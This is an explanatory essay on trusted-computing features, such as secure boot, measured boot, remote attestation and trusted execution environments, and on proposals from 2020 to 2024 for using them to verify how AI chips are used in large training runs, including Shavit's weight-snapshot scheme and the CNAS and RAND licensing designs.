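# Trusted-computing features as building blocks for AI chip governance

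## What trusted computing is, and what a check on a training run must show

Trusted computing is a family of techniques, built partly into hardware, that restrict which programs a computer runs, record which ones it has loaded, and report that record to a remote party. Companies developed them for commercial reasons. For example, a bank may want its systems to refuse a transaction with a machine whose software someone has altered.

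Between 2020 and early 2024, several researchers proposed another use for trusted computing, which was to check how the owners of large numbers of AI chips use them. A government that limits the training of powerful AI models, or two governments that agree on such limits, need a way to find out what a distant data center has been computing. Much of the appeal was that chips already on the market seemed able to report on themselves, so a monitoring scheme might need new firmware and procedures but not a new generation of chips.

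This literature often borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover runs the chips and makes a claim about their use, and the verifier checks the claim. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover may be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) also assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule, but will try it only if it can still appear compliant.

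### Hashes, signatures and firmware

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare files by comparing hashes, without handing over the files.

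A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The owner of the private key uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the message since. Certificates identify the key's owner, which the public key alone does not show. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given company or device. Certificates form chains in which a manufacturer's root key signs the key of a product line, which signs the key of one chip. Someone who trusts the root key can check each link down to the chip.

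Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, and a device keeps it in memory that survives a loss of power. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the order in which a server starts. Code in read-only memory runs first, then the firmware, then a bootloader that finds the operating system, then the operating system's kernel. If the machine hosts virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine), a program called a hypervisor manages them. The user's application starts last.

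The order matters because each stage loads the next, so an attacker who controls an early stage can control everything after it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2021), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of LoJax, malware discovered in 2018. LoJax was stored in a computer's firmware, so it survived a reinstallation of the operating system, and standard virus scans did not detect it. Firmware is also an attractive place to monitor a chip's activity, because it sits below the programs being monitored.

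### Root of trust, secure boot and measured boot

If each stage checks the next, the chain must start with something that nothing checks. This is the root of trust, which NIST's *roots of trust* entry defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." In a chip it typically consists of a small amount of code in read-only memory and a secret key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon, often by burning microscopic fuses. Keeping the code small helps because everyone must take each line of it on faith. Making the root permanent also helps because, as Bartock and colleagues point out, an attacker can easily overwrite a root of trust that consists only of firmware.

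Secure boot uses the root of trust to keep unapproved firmware out. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with its private key, and the chip carries what it needs to check the signature. At power-on, the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature fails. Each piece then checks the next one up the stack. Whoever holds the signing key decides what firmware the chip can run. This is normally the hardware vendor, though Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to transfer the authority to a verifier. According to TechTarget's account of firmware security, the manufacturer authenticates an update, but the owner authorizes its installation.

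A signature check alone doesn't block an old release with a known flaw, because that release still carries a valid signature. Anti-rollback blocks it by having the chip store a minimum version number, which can only increase, and refuse any firmware below it. A monitoring scheme would depend heavily on this feature. Shavit notes that if a manufacturer has already signed and shipped firmware without any logging, chips may need anti-rollback to stop a prover from going back to it.

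Measured boot blocks nothing. Instead, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before handing over control, and the hardware keeps the result. These hashes are the measurements. A chip does not need a separate slot for each, because it can fold them into one register by a rule called extension:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and the boot record clears only at a restart. A malicious bootloader therefore cannot hide, because the stage before it has already recorded its hash.

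Many machines use both methods. Secure boot alone gives a remote party no evidence, because an outsider cannot tell whether the chip checked its firmware. To provide that evidence, the device has to sign its measurements and send them.

### One attestation exchange, step by step

Remote attestation is the procedure for doing that. Its common vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The document's formal status is informational, though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and messages and leaves the exact protocol to others. The Attester is the device that reports on itself, and the report it sends is called Evidence. The Verifier appraises the Evidence, and the Relying Party acts on the outcome.

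Suppose that a verifier wants to know which firmware a particular chip in a prover's data center has loaded.

1. The groundwork happens at the factory. The manufacturer gives the chip a private key that never leaves it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. In doing so it acts as an Endorser, a party that vouches for the device. The manufacturer also supplies the hashes of its approved firmware, known as reference values.
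2. The chip starts up and measures each piece of code as it loads.
3. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip puts the nonce together with its measurements, signs the whole with its private key, and returns the result along with its certificates.
5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key, of which it already holds a trusted copy, and checks the signature on the report.
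6. Finally the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. If they match, it accepts that a genuine chip loaded the approved firmware.

Each check blocks a different way to cheat. Without the nonce, the prover could record one good report and keep replaying it. Without the certificate check, the prover could write a program that imitates a chip and signs reports with a key the prover generated. Without the comparison with reference values, the verifier would learn that a genuine chip had loaded some software, but not which software.

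Two details of the exchange, the age of the measurements and the identity of the chip, matter more for AI chips than for laptops. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked, but the measurements inside may date from a start-up weeks earlier. A manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not who owns it or where it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The company needs a list of individual device keys, and so does a verifier checking that the chip answering is one the prover declared.

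The roles in RFC 9334 do not map one to one onto the parties in a governance scheme. A single organization may be both Verifier and Relying Party, and below the verifier fills both roles. The Attester is the chip, not the prover who owns it. The manufacturer is usually both the Endorser and the source of reference values, so both sides have to rely on it as a third party. Someone must also run the checking service. NVIDIA and Microsoft ran it in a trial of confidential AI evaluation that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They add that anyone could run it in principle, but the participants would then have to trust that provider.

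An AI server has a central processor (CPU) and several graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI, and each of these devices can attest. RFC 9334 treats such a machine as a composite device, in which a lead Attester collects Evidence from the others and forwards it with its own.

All this establishes code identity, meaning which exact program the chip loaded, but not what the program then did or what data it used.

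### Trusted execution environments and the products that led to them

The features so far deal with the integrity of software, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) adds secrecy. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or alter by software. In one common design, the processor uses a key that no software can reach to encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and can observe which addresses the program uses, but it can read only ciphertext. The hardware also measures what it loads into the area, so a remote user can demand an attestation before sending anything secret.

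A TEE protects data only while the data is inside it. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a software assistant inside a TEE in a commercial cloud. The cloud operator cannot read the assistant's data. But if the assistant sends each request to a language model elsewhere, the company that runs the model can read all the data in those requests, even though the TEE is working as designed.

Commercial trusted computing began with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip separate from the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded in 2003, maintains the TPM specification and released version 2.0 in 2014. A TPM holds keys unique to it and stores the measurements from a measured boot. It was designed to protect both from malicious software on the same machine. It does not protect running programs, and another component must supply the measurements.

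ARM, whose processor designs are used in most phones, launched TrustZone in 2004. TrustZone divides a processor's memory into a normal world and a secure world, and blocks software in the normal world from accessing the secure one. A phone maker can use it to keep payment keys or fingerprint data out of reach of the phone's apps and main operating system.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) followed in 2015 and extended the idea to rented computers. SGX protects a single application from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. This let customers run sensitive code on a cloud company's server without trusting the company's software. Early versions were inconvenient because they had little protected memory and developers had to write programs specially for them.

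Confidential virtual machines removed most of that burden by putting the boundary around a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs inside with little change. AMD sold its first processors with SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) in 2021, and Intel followed with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) in 2023. Both protect a cloud customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor and the staff who run it.

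All of these products protected only work done on the CPU. AI work needs GPUs, which have their own processors and memory, and data lost its protection when it moved from the CPU's protected area to a GPU. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip announced in 2022, was the first GPU to support confidential computing, the industry's term for the use of TEEs. Its confidential mode extends a CPU's TEE to the GPU.

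In the server products, the untrusted party is whoever operates the machine. The same is true in a check on AI training, where the prover operates the chips. The aim carries over less well, because a cloud customer wants to hide a workload from the operator, while a verifier wants to learn something about the operator's own workload. The prover will agree to this only if the verifier learns nothing else.

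### What a large training run looks like

Training a large neural network means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, in thousands or millions of small steps, each computed from a batch of data. The weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them into shards across many chips, connected by very fast links so that they can work on each step together. In 2023, Shavit described runs that used hundreds or thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Baker and colleagues set their threshold for "large-scale" at thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and noted that by early 2025 frontier development was already using close to hundreds of thousands. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, because that total does not depend on how many chips share the work or for how long. GPT-3, OpenAI's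 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Google's 2022 model PaLM took about 2.6 × 10²⁴. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, Shavit's figure for the H100 chip, PaLM would take about 30,000 chip-days, or a thousand chips for a month. A real run would take longer, because no cluster keeps every chip at full speed.

A training run of this size is hard to hide completely because it needs a building, a power supply and many chips from a few suppliers. But outside observers cannot tell what the run is for, because the same hardware can train either a permitted model or a forbidden one, and the two runs may differ only in their code and data.

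### What the verifier needs to establish

Most schemes begin with the prover confidentially declaring which clusters it owns and what it ran on them, including the models, training data and code. Baker and colleagues, who adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, identify three conditions that would have to hold for the verifier to conclude that no large-scale violation took place.

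**Accuracy** requires that the declared workloads be the ones that ran. If a prover declares that a cluster spent the spring training a certain model on certain data, the verifier needs grounds to believe that this computation produced that model. The obvious way to cheat is to submit the records of a harmless run in place of the real one.

A check on a training run must show that the run complied with the rule, because an honest declaration can still describe a violation. The prover might list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences and hope that nobody looks. What the verifier must examine depends on the rule. Shavit lists four possibilities, which may apply alone or in combination: total training compute, the contents of the data, the training settings and the finished model's scores on chosen tests. For example, a rule might say that a model with more than a certain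 amount of training in writing code must not exceed a certain score on a test of hacking. The prover will want the verifier to check compliance without receiving its weights or data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Verifying compliance does not ensure that the rule prevents the harm that worries its drafters.

**Completeness** requires the declared workloads to account for all the large-scale computing that the prover did. The prover may run undeclared workloads on a cluster that the verifier knows about, or use a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. Unlike the other two claims, completeness is a claim that something did not happen, so a verifier can't establish it by confirming that every declared run was accurately described and lawful. The verifier also needs an independent estimate of the prover's total computing, which is why Baker and colleagues frame the task as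 accounting for chips and their use. They considered tracking other inputs, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a device that records hashes of all traffic into and out of a data center, for clusters of around 100,000 chips. The device is meant to detect undeclared work on known clusters, and its hashes also provide raw evidence for checking accuracy. The paper does not address hidden clusters or try to judge whether declared work obeys the rule.

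If all three needs are met, no large-scale violation occurred. A prover who means to cheat will target the need with the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it, however good the others are. The real chance is slightly lower, because a prover could put half of a forbidden run in a false declaration and the other half on a hidden cluster, keeping each half below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that matters.

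Not every purpose requires all three. A developer who wants only to prove that a particular model came from a particular training process needs accuracy, and perhaps some test of the model's properties. Enforcing a limit on how large any training run may be also requires completeness, because a prover who exceeds the limit has a strong incentive not to declare the run.

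## What the early proposals assumed, 2020 to early 2024

In 2020, people writing about secure hardware for AI thought chipmakers still had to develop most of it. By January 2024, some wrote that much of it was already on the market. Chips had changed in the meantime, most obviously with NVIDIA's H100, but the later writers also wanted chips to do different things. A feature that protects a customer's data from a cloud company may not help prove how that company trained a model. Each writer's assumptions therefore make sense only in light of that writer's goals.

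### Enclaves on general-purpose chips

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, set out ways for AI developers to back up what they say about their systems. The part on secure hardware is about privacy and theft. A developer might want to show, for example, that nobody can copy a model or read its training data. Brundage and colleagues treated remote attestation as an established technique. They considered secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, established only on what they called commodity hardware, which included CPUs and GPUs but not accelerators designed purely for machine learning, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. Researchers had demonstrated some machine learning inside an enclave on GPUs, but Brundage and colleagues thought that enclaves there still had to become more practical.

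The early proposals cited one performance result. Researchers had trained ResNet-32, a small neural network, with Myelin, a system that uses a CPU's enclave. Each epoch, or full pass through the training data, took 12.9 minutes, and the trained network reached 90.8% accuracy. Without the enclave, the figures were 12.3 minutes and 92.4%. The enclave slowed training by only about 5%, but both runs used CPUs, so the comparison leaves out the slowdown from doing without accelerators, which the largest models already depended on.

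Brundage and colleagues doubted, for economic reasons, that enclaves would spread to specialized accelerators on their own. A designer has to pay for the security work again with each new chip design and can recover that cost only from sales of that design. Accelerator generations can be short and production runs small, and many designers were small compared with Intel or NVIDIA. Some chip layouts might also be unsuited to enclaves and need another kind of protection.

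They recommended that industry and academia either develop security features for accelerators or agree on good practice for using secure hardware in machine learning. One such practice would be to run the sensitive part of a computation in a CPU's enclave and the rest on an untrusted accelerator. They were most interested in guaranteeing that a model would never leave a particular chip, with remote attestation to prove it.

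That guarantee would not show a government how large a training run was. To measure that, Brundage and colleagues asked one or more AI laboratories to account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project. An auditor, they noted, could then spot an organization that owned more computing power than its declared projects had used. This early form of the completeness check assumed honest records but no special hardware. Brundage and colleagues also warned that even honest developers had no standard way to count computing use, since one project may mix different chips, numerical precisions and parts of older models.

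*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021) made modest assumptions about hardware in its proposals for arms control. It dealt with military machines such as drones, where an inspector wants to know whether an AI controls some function, such as firing a weapon. The inspector would first open the machine and look for AI chips. To catch later changes, the inspector would hash the approved code, and the owner would fit the machine with a device that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result. This is close to remote attestation, but Mittelsteadt calls the device "theoretical" and doesn't build it on a TPM or any other root of trust. The weakness Mittelsteadt discusses is that someone might break the hash function, which is indeed very unlikely. It would be easier to show the device a saved copy of the approved code while the machine runs something else. Preventing this requires a protected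 measurement of the code that actually loads, which a root of trust provides.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) extended these proposals to large training runs. Under the kind of treaty Baker imagines, states would have to ensure that advanced AI chips have certain features, including a unique identifier and perhaps a tamper-evident log of the chip's activity. Inspectors would pick chips at random by their identifiers and check them for tampering, with video surveillance and human informants as further safeguards. Baker does not claim that chips on the market had such a log. Baker's list of things still to develop begins with secure, private and affordable ways to check the hardware, and Baker's confidence that this was technically possible rested largely on a 2023 paper by Shavit.

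### A log of the weights

Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save weight snapshots as a record of what they have worked on. A snapshot is a copy or hash of the part of a model's weights that a chip holds in memory at a random moment.

1. The chipmaker writes firmware that contains a logging routine, and from then on signs no firmware without it. The chip refuses to run unsigned firmware.
2. At every tick of the chip's clock, there is a very small probability that the firmware raises an interrupt, a signal that suspends whatever program is running.
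3. During the pause, the chip sends a copy of its weight shard, ω, to the server's CPU (the host), which saves it in storage that the prover controls.
4. The firmware also computes a hash of the same memory, h = H(ω). It either stores h on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or has the chip sign h and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case the chip does not resume work until the server has acknowledged receipt.
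5. Later, the verifier obtains h and asks the prover to explain it. The prover must supply a matching training transcript, the record of data, settings and intermediate weights from which someone can partly re-run the training.
6. The two parties check the transcript together and then test whether the training it describes obeyed the rule.

The snapshots have to come at random times because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The verifier receives only a hash of each snapshot, which keeps the weights secret but prevents the prover from substituting different ones later.

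A single shard is useless by itself, since the verifier does not know the rest of the weights or even how many shards there are, but it can help test a prover's account of the whole run because it is so improbable. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and even if each is rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2 to the power of a million possible shards. The one in memory is the nearly deterministic product of particular data, in a particular order, with particular settings. To lie about the run, a prover must find another plausible history that ends in exactly those numbers.

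Snapshots can be rare. In Shavit's worked examples, each chip takes one every ten days on average, and at that rate about 95% of the chips in a month-long run would hold at least one. Taking fewer snapshots delays the run less, because the chips in a large run work in step and all of them may have to wait while one takes its snapshot.

Shavit lists in a footnote what the chip must be able to do for all this to work:

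- verify its firmware before running it, so that the prover cannot install a version without the logging routine
- attest to its firmware, so that the verifier knows which version is running
- prevent rollback to older signed firmware
- sign, authenticate and encrypt messages, for example when it sends a hash to the verifier's server
- let the firmware interrupt the program that is running
- let the firmware read the device's memory
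- let the firmware run code on the chip's main processor, because hashing so much memory would otherwise take too long

The first four are trusted-computing features, and Shavit describes them as standard components of a hardware security module, a dedicated device for holding keys and doing cryptography. The other three concern how much control the firmware has over the rest of the chip. A chip could have flawless secure boot and attestation and still be unable to take a snapshot of the weights because its security processor can't access the memory that holds them. A reader who sees attestation listed in a product brochure therefore learns only about the first four features.

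Shavit mostly assumes these features rather than documenting them. The paper notes that many of them are good security practice anyway and "may already be present" in some AI chips, citing NVIDIA's own overview of the H100. Shavit also cites a precedent for restrictive firmware, NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining in some of its graphics cards. That precedent supports the signing requirement, but it doesn't show that firmware can read and hash a model's weights during a training run.

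For chips that cannot attest to their firmware, Shavit proposes that the owner permanently join the chip to a host CPU that has the necessary hardware, and that the CPU direct the logging. Shavit suggests the same remedy in an appendix for consumer graphics cards, if these ever become useful for large-scale training. The idea gets only a few lines, and it leaves part of the problem unsolved. The CPU can prove which logging program it loaded, but it still has to get the true contents of the accelerator's memory from the accelerator, whose firmware nobody has measured. The joint also has to be physical, so someone has to go to the data center to fit it.

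Shavit accepted that a firmware update might not reach every chip. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the required features. Some of these chips might be impossible to retrofit, and governments might be unable to find them. The scheme would therefore miss any training run small enough to fit on unmonitored chips. Shavit expected this limitation to matter less as newer chips outpaced the old ones.

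### What the snapshots would still need

Several parts of the scheme were missing in 2023, even on a chip with every feature in the footnote, and Shavit acknowledges most of these gaps.

The firmware needs a way to know where the weights are. Different training programs store them in different regions of memory, and a prover allowed to name the region could name the wrong one. The chip might therefore also log the compiled program it was running, so that the verifier can later work out how that program used its memory. Alternatively, a server that the verifier trusts could approve and sign each training program before the chip agrees to run it. Shavit calls this option more invasive. It also requires more of the chip than ordinary secure boot, which checks the firmware and leaves the owner free to run any program on top of it. The chip would have to check the owner's programs too, much as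 Apple's App Store controls what an iPhone can run.

The chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell a training run from an unrelated job that should be exempt. Until someone finds one, some chips have to run without the logging firmware. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor, which is far from complete coverage. Shavit hoped that verifiers could use their leverage to increase the monitored share over time.

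A prover could also cheat by leaving the old firmware in place, training a forbidden model, and installing the new version shortly before the inspectors arrive. A visit alone would not rule this out, so the chip has to attest remotely, at an earlier date, that it has made the update. If the chipmaker sides with the prover, the signed firmware may contain a back door that switches the logging off. Shavit thought that open designs would help, because a suspicious government could examine them. He cited OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust from a Google project, and Caliptra, a root of trust that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to integrate.

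The largest gap is in checking the transcript, and it has nothing to do with chip features. Re-running the whole training would cost as much as the original run. It would also not give exactly the same weights, since tiny hardware-level differences accumulate. Shavit borrows a shortcut from a line of research called proof of learning, whose aim is to show who trained a model. The prover saves the full weights at regular intervals, every k training steps. The verifier picks some of these intervals, starts from the saved weights W(i), repeats the k steps on the recorded data, and obtains its own version, W′(i+k). It accepts the interval if

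‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

meaning that the distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights is smaller than an allowance, ε, for noise.

Researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and a verifier of training rules faces a tougher opponent. Proof of learning was designed to catch a cheat who did not train the model and has only the finished weights and the training data, without the order in which the run used the data. In Shavit's setting, the cheat trained the model, knows the true transcript, and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, the proof of training transcript. A protocol is J-efficient if the verifier's check takes at most time J, and F-hard if no method running in less than time F can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that the verifier would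 probably accept. The protocol should have a small J and a very large F. Shavit left the search for one to future work.

A few of the partial defenses again rely on the chip. The firmware could log a hash of the training data and settings when a run begins, before the prover knows what the weights will be at a later snapshot. The prover therefore cannot prepare a false history that leads to those weights. This fails when the data are generated during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions.

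For the joint check, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster," cut off from outside networks, where the prover can bring its secret data and the verifier can run tests without seeing that data. Both sides have to trust the chips in that cluster, so the scheme depends on trustworthy hardware in two places. Shavit concedes that compatible clusters of this kind may be quite hard to maintain.

Shavit did not expect the security features to hold against a determined state. An owner with unlimited physical access can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. The scheme therefore includes physical inspections of randomly chosen chips, with a formula for how many to inspect, and treats remote reports as enough only for provers who would not physically tamper with their chips.

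### Chips that need permission to run

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the most confident statement about existing hardware. Its report *Secure, Governable Chips* said that "much of the required functionality" was already widely deployed, including on the most advanced AI chips, and that products from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA had many of the necessary features.

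Unlike Shavit, CNAS wanted to use chips first to help enforce export controls. The United States had restricted sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022, but smuggling was undermining the restrictions. Checks on large training runs, under a treaty or domestic reporting rules, would come later and use the same technical platform.

The features CNAS cites are in daily use, but they differ in how strongly they show that a chip can resist its own owner. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Google both owns the chips and verifies them, so the party with physical control has no reason to defeat the check. iPhones block unauthorized applications, and some multiplayer games use the TPM in a player's computer to prevent cheating. These cases are closer to AI chip governance because the device's owner may want to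 defeat the mechanism. But someone cheating in a game does not have a government's laboratories, and the game company loses little if a few players succeed.

CNAS sketches an architecture in which every high-performance data-center AI chip has a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where the rules require it, the module would also check for a current operating license, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically for each chip. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

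The requirement to be up to date is stricter than anti-rollback, which doesn't make anyone install a new version. Under the CNAS design, owners would have to install updates, so a manufacturer that fixed a firmware flaw could be sure the fix reached every working chip. This would also close the loophole that worried Shavit, in which a prover delays the update until the inspectors are on their way.

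A regulator could enforce the rules by letting a chip's license lapse if the chip was found with a smuggler or its owner refused a legally required check. In that check, the owner would report how much computing a training run had used, or which dataset, and a TEE would let the verifier trust the report without seeing the owner's data. To check which dataset was used, CNAS points to a protocol that Shavit and two co-authors published in 2023. CNAS presents these voluntary-looking exchanges as an alternative to secret monitoring and hardware back doors.

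Enforcing a license and supporting a claim about training require very different things from a chip. To enforce a license, a module has to check a signature and be able to halt the chip, but it doesn't need to know anything about the program that is running. To support a claim about training, the hardware has to connect its report to the actual computation, which is why Shavit needed interrupts, access to memory and a transcript protocol that nobody had yet found. The phrase "much of the required functionality" can therefore be accurate for licenses but overstated for training runs. CNAS said that AI chips at the time had some components of the architecture but not others. It judged that chipmakers could probably close these gaps with moderate effort, and it named security against tampering as the main technical challenge, with an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading firms.

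How much security a chip needs depends on its owner, and CNAS distinguishes settings that are minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. A covertly adversarial owner, like Shavit's prover, breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Tamper evidence can be enough against such an owner if inspectors visit from time to time, because the owner fears leaving traces of an attack. An openly adversarial owner, such as a country that has decided to keep the chips and ignore the agreement, doesn't mind being caught, so the chip itself has to resist the attack.

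CNAS proposed introducing the mechanisms in stages. Firmware updates could come first, putting an early form of license on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, as an extra precaution for exports that were going ahead anyway. Tamper-evident devices would follow. Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. Only the first stage would retrofit existing chips with firmware alone, and it would give the least protection. All stages would need some way to track who owns the chips.

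In the same month RAND, an American research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. The paper had a still narrower purpose, to find technical features that would make a chip safe enough to exempt from the American export restrictions, and it described two. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet. With fixed networking sets, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, so a buyer cannot join many small groups into a cluster for large-scale training.

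Both mechanisms require the chip to hold a secret key and check for a valid signature or a permitted neighbor. Neither examines the workload, so there is no need to interpret what a chip has computed. Shavit had suggested restricting the connections of chips that are exempt from monitoring, such as those for education or small-scale research, but had no method for confirming afterwards how an owner had wired them. Fixed sets would reduce the need for that check because the chip itself enforces the restriction. But a fixed set also limits legitimate users, and it cannot distinguish a permitted large run from a forbidden one.

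*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists offline licensing as a future possibility, along with chips that report their location so that owners can show they have not passed the chips on to a restricted buyer.

### The comparison with copy protection

The press soon repeated the claim that the necessary hardware already existed. In January 2024, Wired wrote that NVIDIA's training chips "already come with secure cryptographic modules" (excerpted on the CNAS website in Fist 2024). The article also mentioned a November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a startup. That demonstration used the security module of an Intel CPU to restrict the use of an AI model. It didn't show that an AI chip could report on or block its own training runs.

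Critics soon pointed out that remote attestation and tamper detection had been combined before in digital rights management (DRM), which sellers of films and games use to control what buyers do with their copies. The comparison is encouraging about scale, since it confirms that companies can ship such mechanisms in enormous numbers, but discouraging about security. In both cases the seller puts a secret into a device and then gives the device to the person it wants to restrain, who can study it for as long as necessary. A game publisher can tolerate some piracy, but a verifier may have far less room for failure, because a government that learns to defeat one chip may be able to repeat the attack on thousands of the same design.

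The proposers had already conceded the core of this objection. Brundage and colleagues noted that researchers had broken some of the assumptions that enclaves rely on. Shavit's scheme included physical inspection. CNAS wrote that companies do not usually build the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, which suggests that in early 2024 its researchers were unsure how strong those features were.

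The main disagreement was about how much work remained. CNAS saw the existing features as a foundation that needed hardening. For someone who takes the comparison with DRM seriously, that hardening is most of the work. The proposals could not settle the question because they relied mainly on the existence of the features and much less on tests of how well they hold up on an AI chip.

The table sets out what each proposal counted as available. For RAND, the entry in the third column is what its two mechanisms imply.

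| Proposal | Purpose | Treated as existing | Treated as missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Protect models and data, and support developers' claims | Remote attestation; TEEs on CPUs and, in demonstrations, on GPUs | TEEs on specialized accelerators; a standard way to count computing |
| Mittelsteadt, 2021 | Check whether AI controls functions of military machines | Hash functions; recognizable AI chips | A device that hashes code and reports remotely |
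| Baker, 2023 | Verify treaties on large-scale training | No specific chip feature | Tamper-evident activity logs; secure, private and affordable inspection methods |
| Shavit, 2023 | Detect training runs that break a rule | By assumption: signed firmware, attestation, anti-rollback, cryptographic messaging, firmware access to memory and processor | Logging firmware; a reliable transcript check; a way to tell training from other work; the basic features on many older chips |
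| CNAS, 2024 | Enforce export controls, and later verify training | "Much" of the functionality, including TEEs and remote attestation | A hardened security module with an operating license; tamper evidence and tamper-proofing |
| RAND, 2024 | Exempt suitably limited chips from export controls | By implication: secret keys and signature checks on the chip | Offline licensing; fixed networking sets |

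## What remote attestation proves about code, and what it leaves open about training

Most of the early proposals treated remote attestation as something that chips could already do. How securely any particular chip does it is a matter for testing. But even flawless attestation has limits, and they follow from what the report contains. Suppose that the hardware has no defects, that nobody has stolen a key, and that a chip answers a verifier's nonce with a report that passes every check. The verifier may then conclude:

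*A genuine device loaded code with hash h at some time between its last restart and the signing of this report, and it signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce.*

This establishes code identity and nothing more. The statement mentions no training run, no dataset and no quantity of computing.

A verifier of AI rules wants to conclude that a certain training run obeyed a certain rule. To get there from the report, the verifier needs at least four more facts:

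- The device went on running the code that it loaded.
- The measurement covers everything that decides what the code does, including settings and data.
- Someone competent has examined the code and the data and found that together they make a permitted run.
- The verifier has reports from all the chips that took part, and knows that they worked on the same model.

Even with all four facts, the verifier could conclude only that this one run followed the rule. To conclude that no run broke it, the verifier must also know that the hardware ran no other large job.

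### Valid reports from forbidden runs

A general-purpose training program could read the dataset, model size and number of training steps from a settings file when it starts. Suppose a company runs this program for ten thousand steps on news articles in March, then for a million steps on a collection of working cyberattacks in April. The program's hash is the same in both months, so the measurements in the two attestation reports match. If a rule forbids the April run, the violation would not be visible in the report, even though the attestation worked as designed.

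The natural remedy is to measure more, by hashing the settings and the dataset along with the program. This helps, but it is easy to leave something out. Gloria Z notes that the security company Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based AI design, heavily stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and the arguments typed when launching a program can all change what it does. Gloria Z thinks that omitting such inputs from the measurement may be the most likely way for these systems to fail, because an adversary can exploit the omission without breaking any cryptography. Two models that behave quite differently can also end up with the same hash if the procedure for hashing their weights doesn't fix the order of the weights, or takes the hash too early in the loading process.

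A launch measurement cannot include data that a model generates during reinforcement learning, because those data do not yet exist at launch. For data that do exist, a hash only identifies them, so a person or trusted program must still inspect their contents.

A launch measurement also doesn't detect changes made after launch. For example, a confidential virtual machine might start with an approved operating system and an approved training program that logs its activity. Two days later, the operator could exploit a flaw in the operating system's kernel and replace one of the program's shared libraries with a version that skips the logging. Requesting attestation again with a fresh nonce wouldn't reveal the change, because the chip would sign the same launch measurement. Designers can make this attack harder by removing everything the job doesn't need, such as the command shell and the tools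 for installing software, but they can't remove the kernel because the GPU's driver depends on it.

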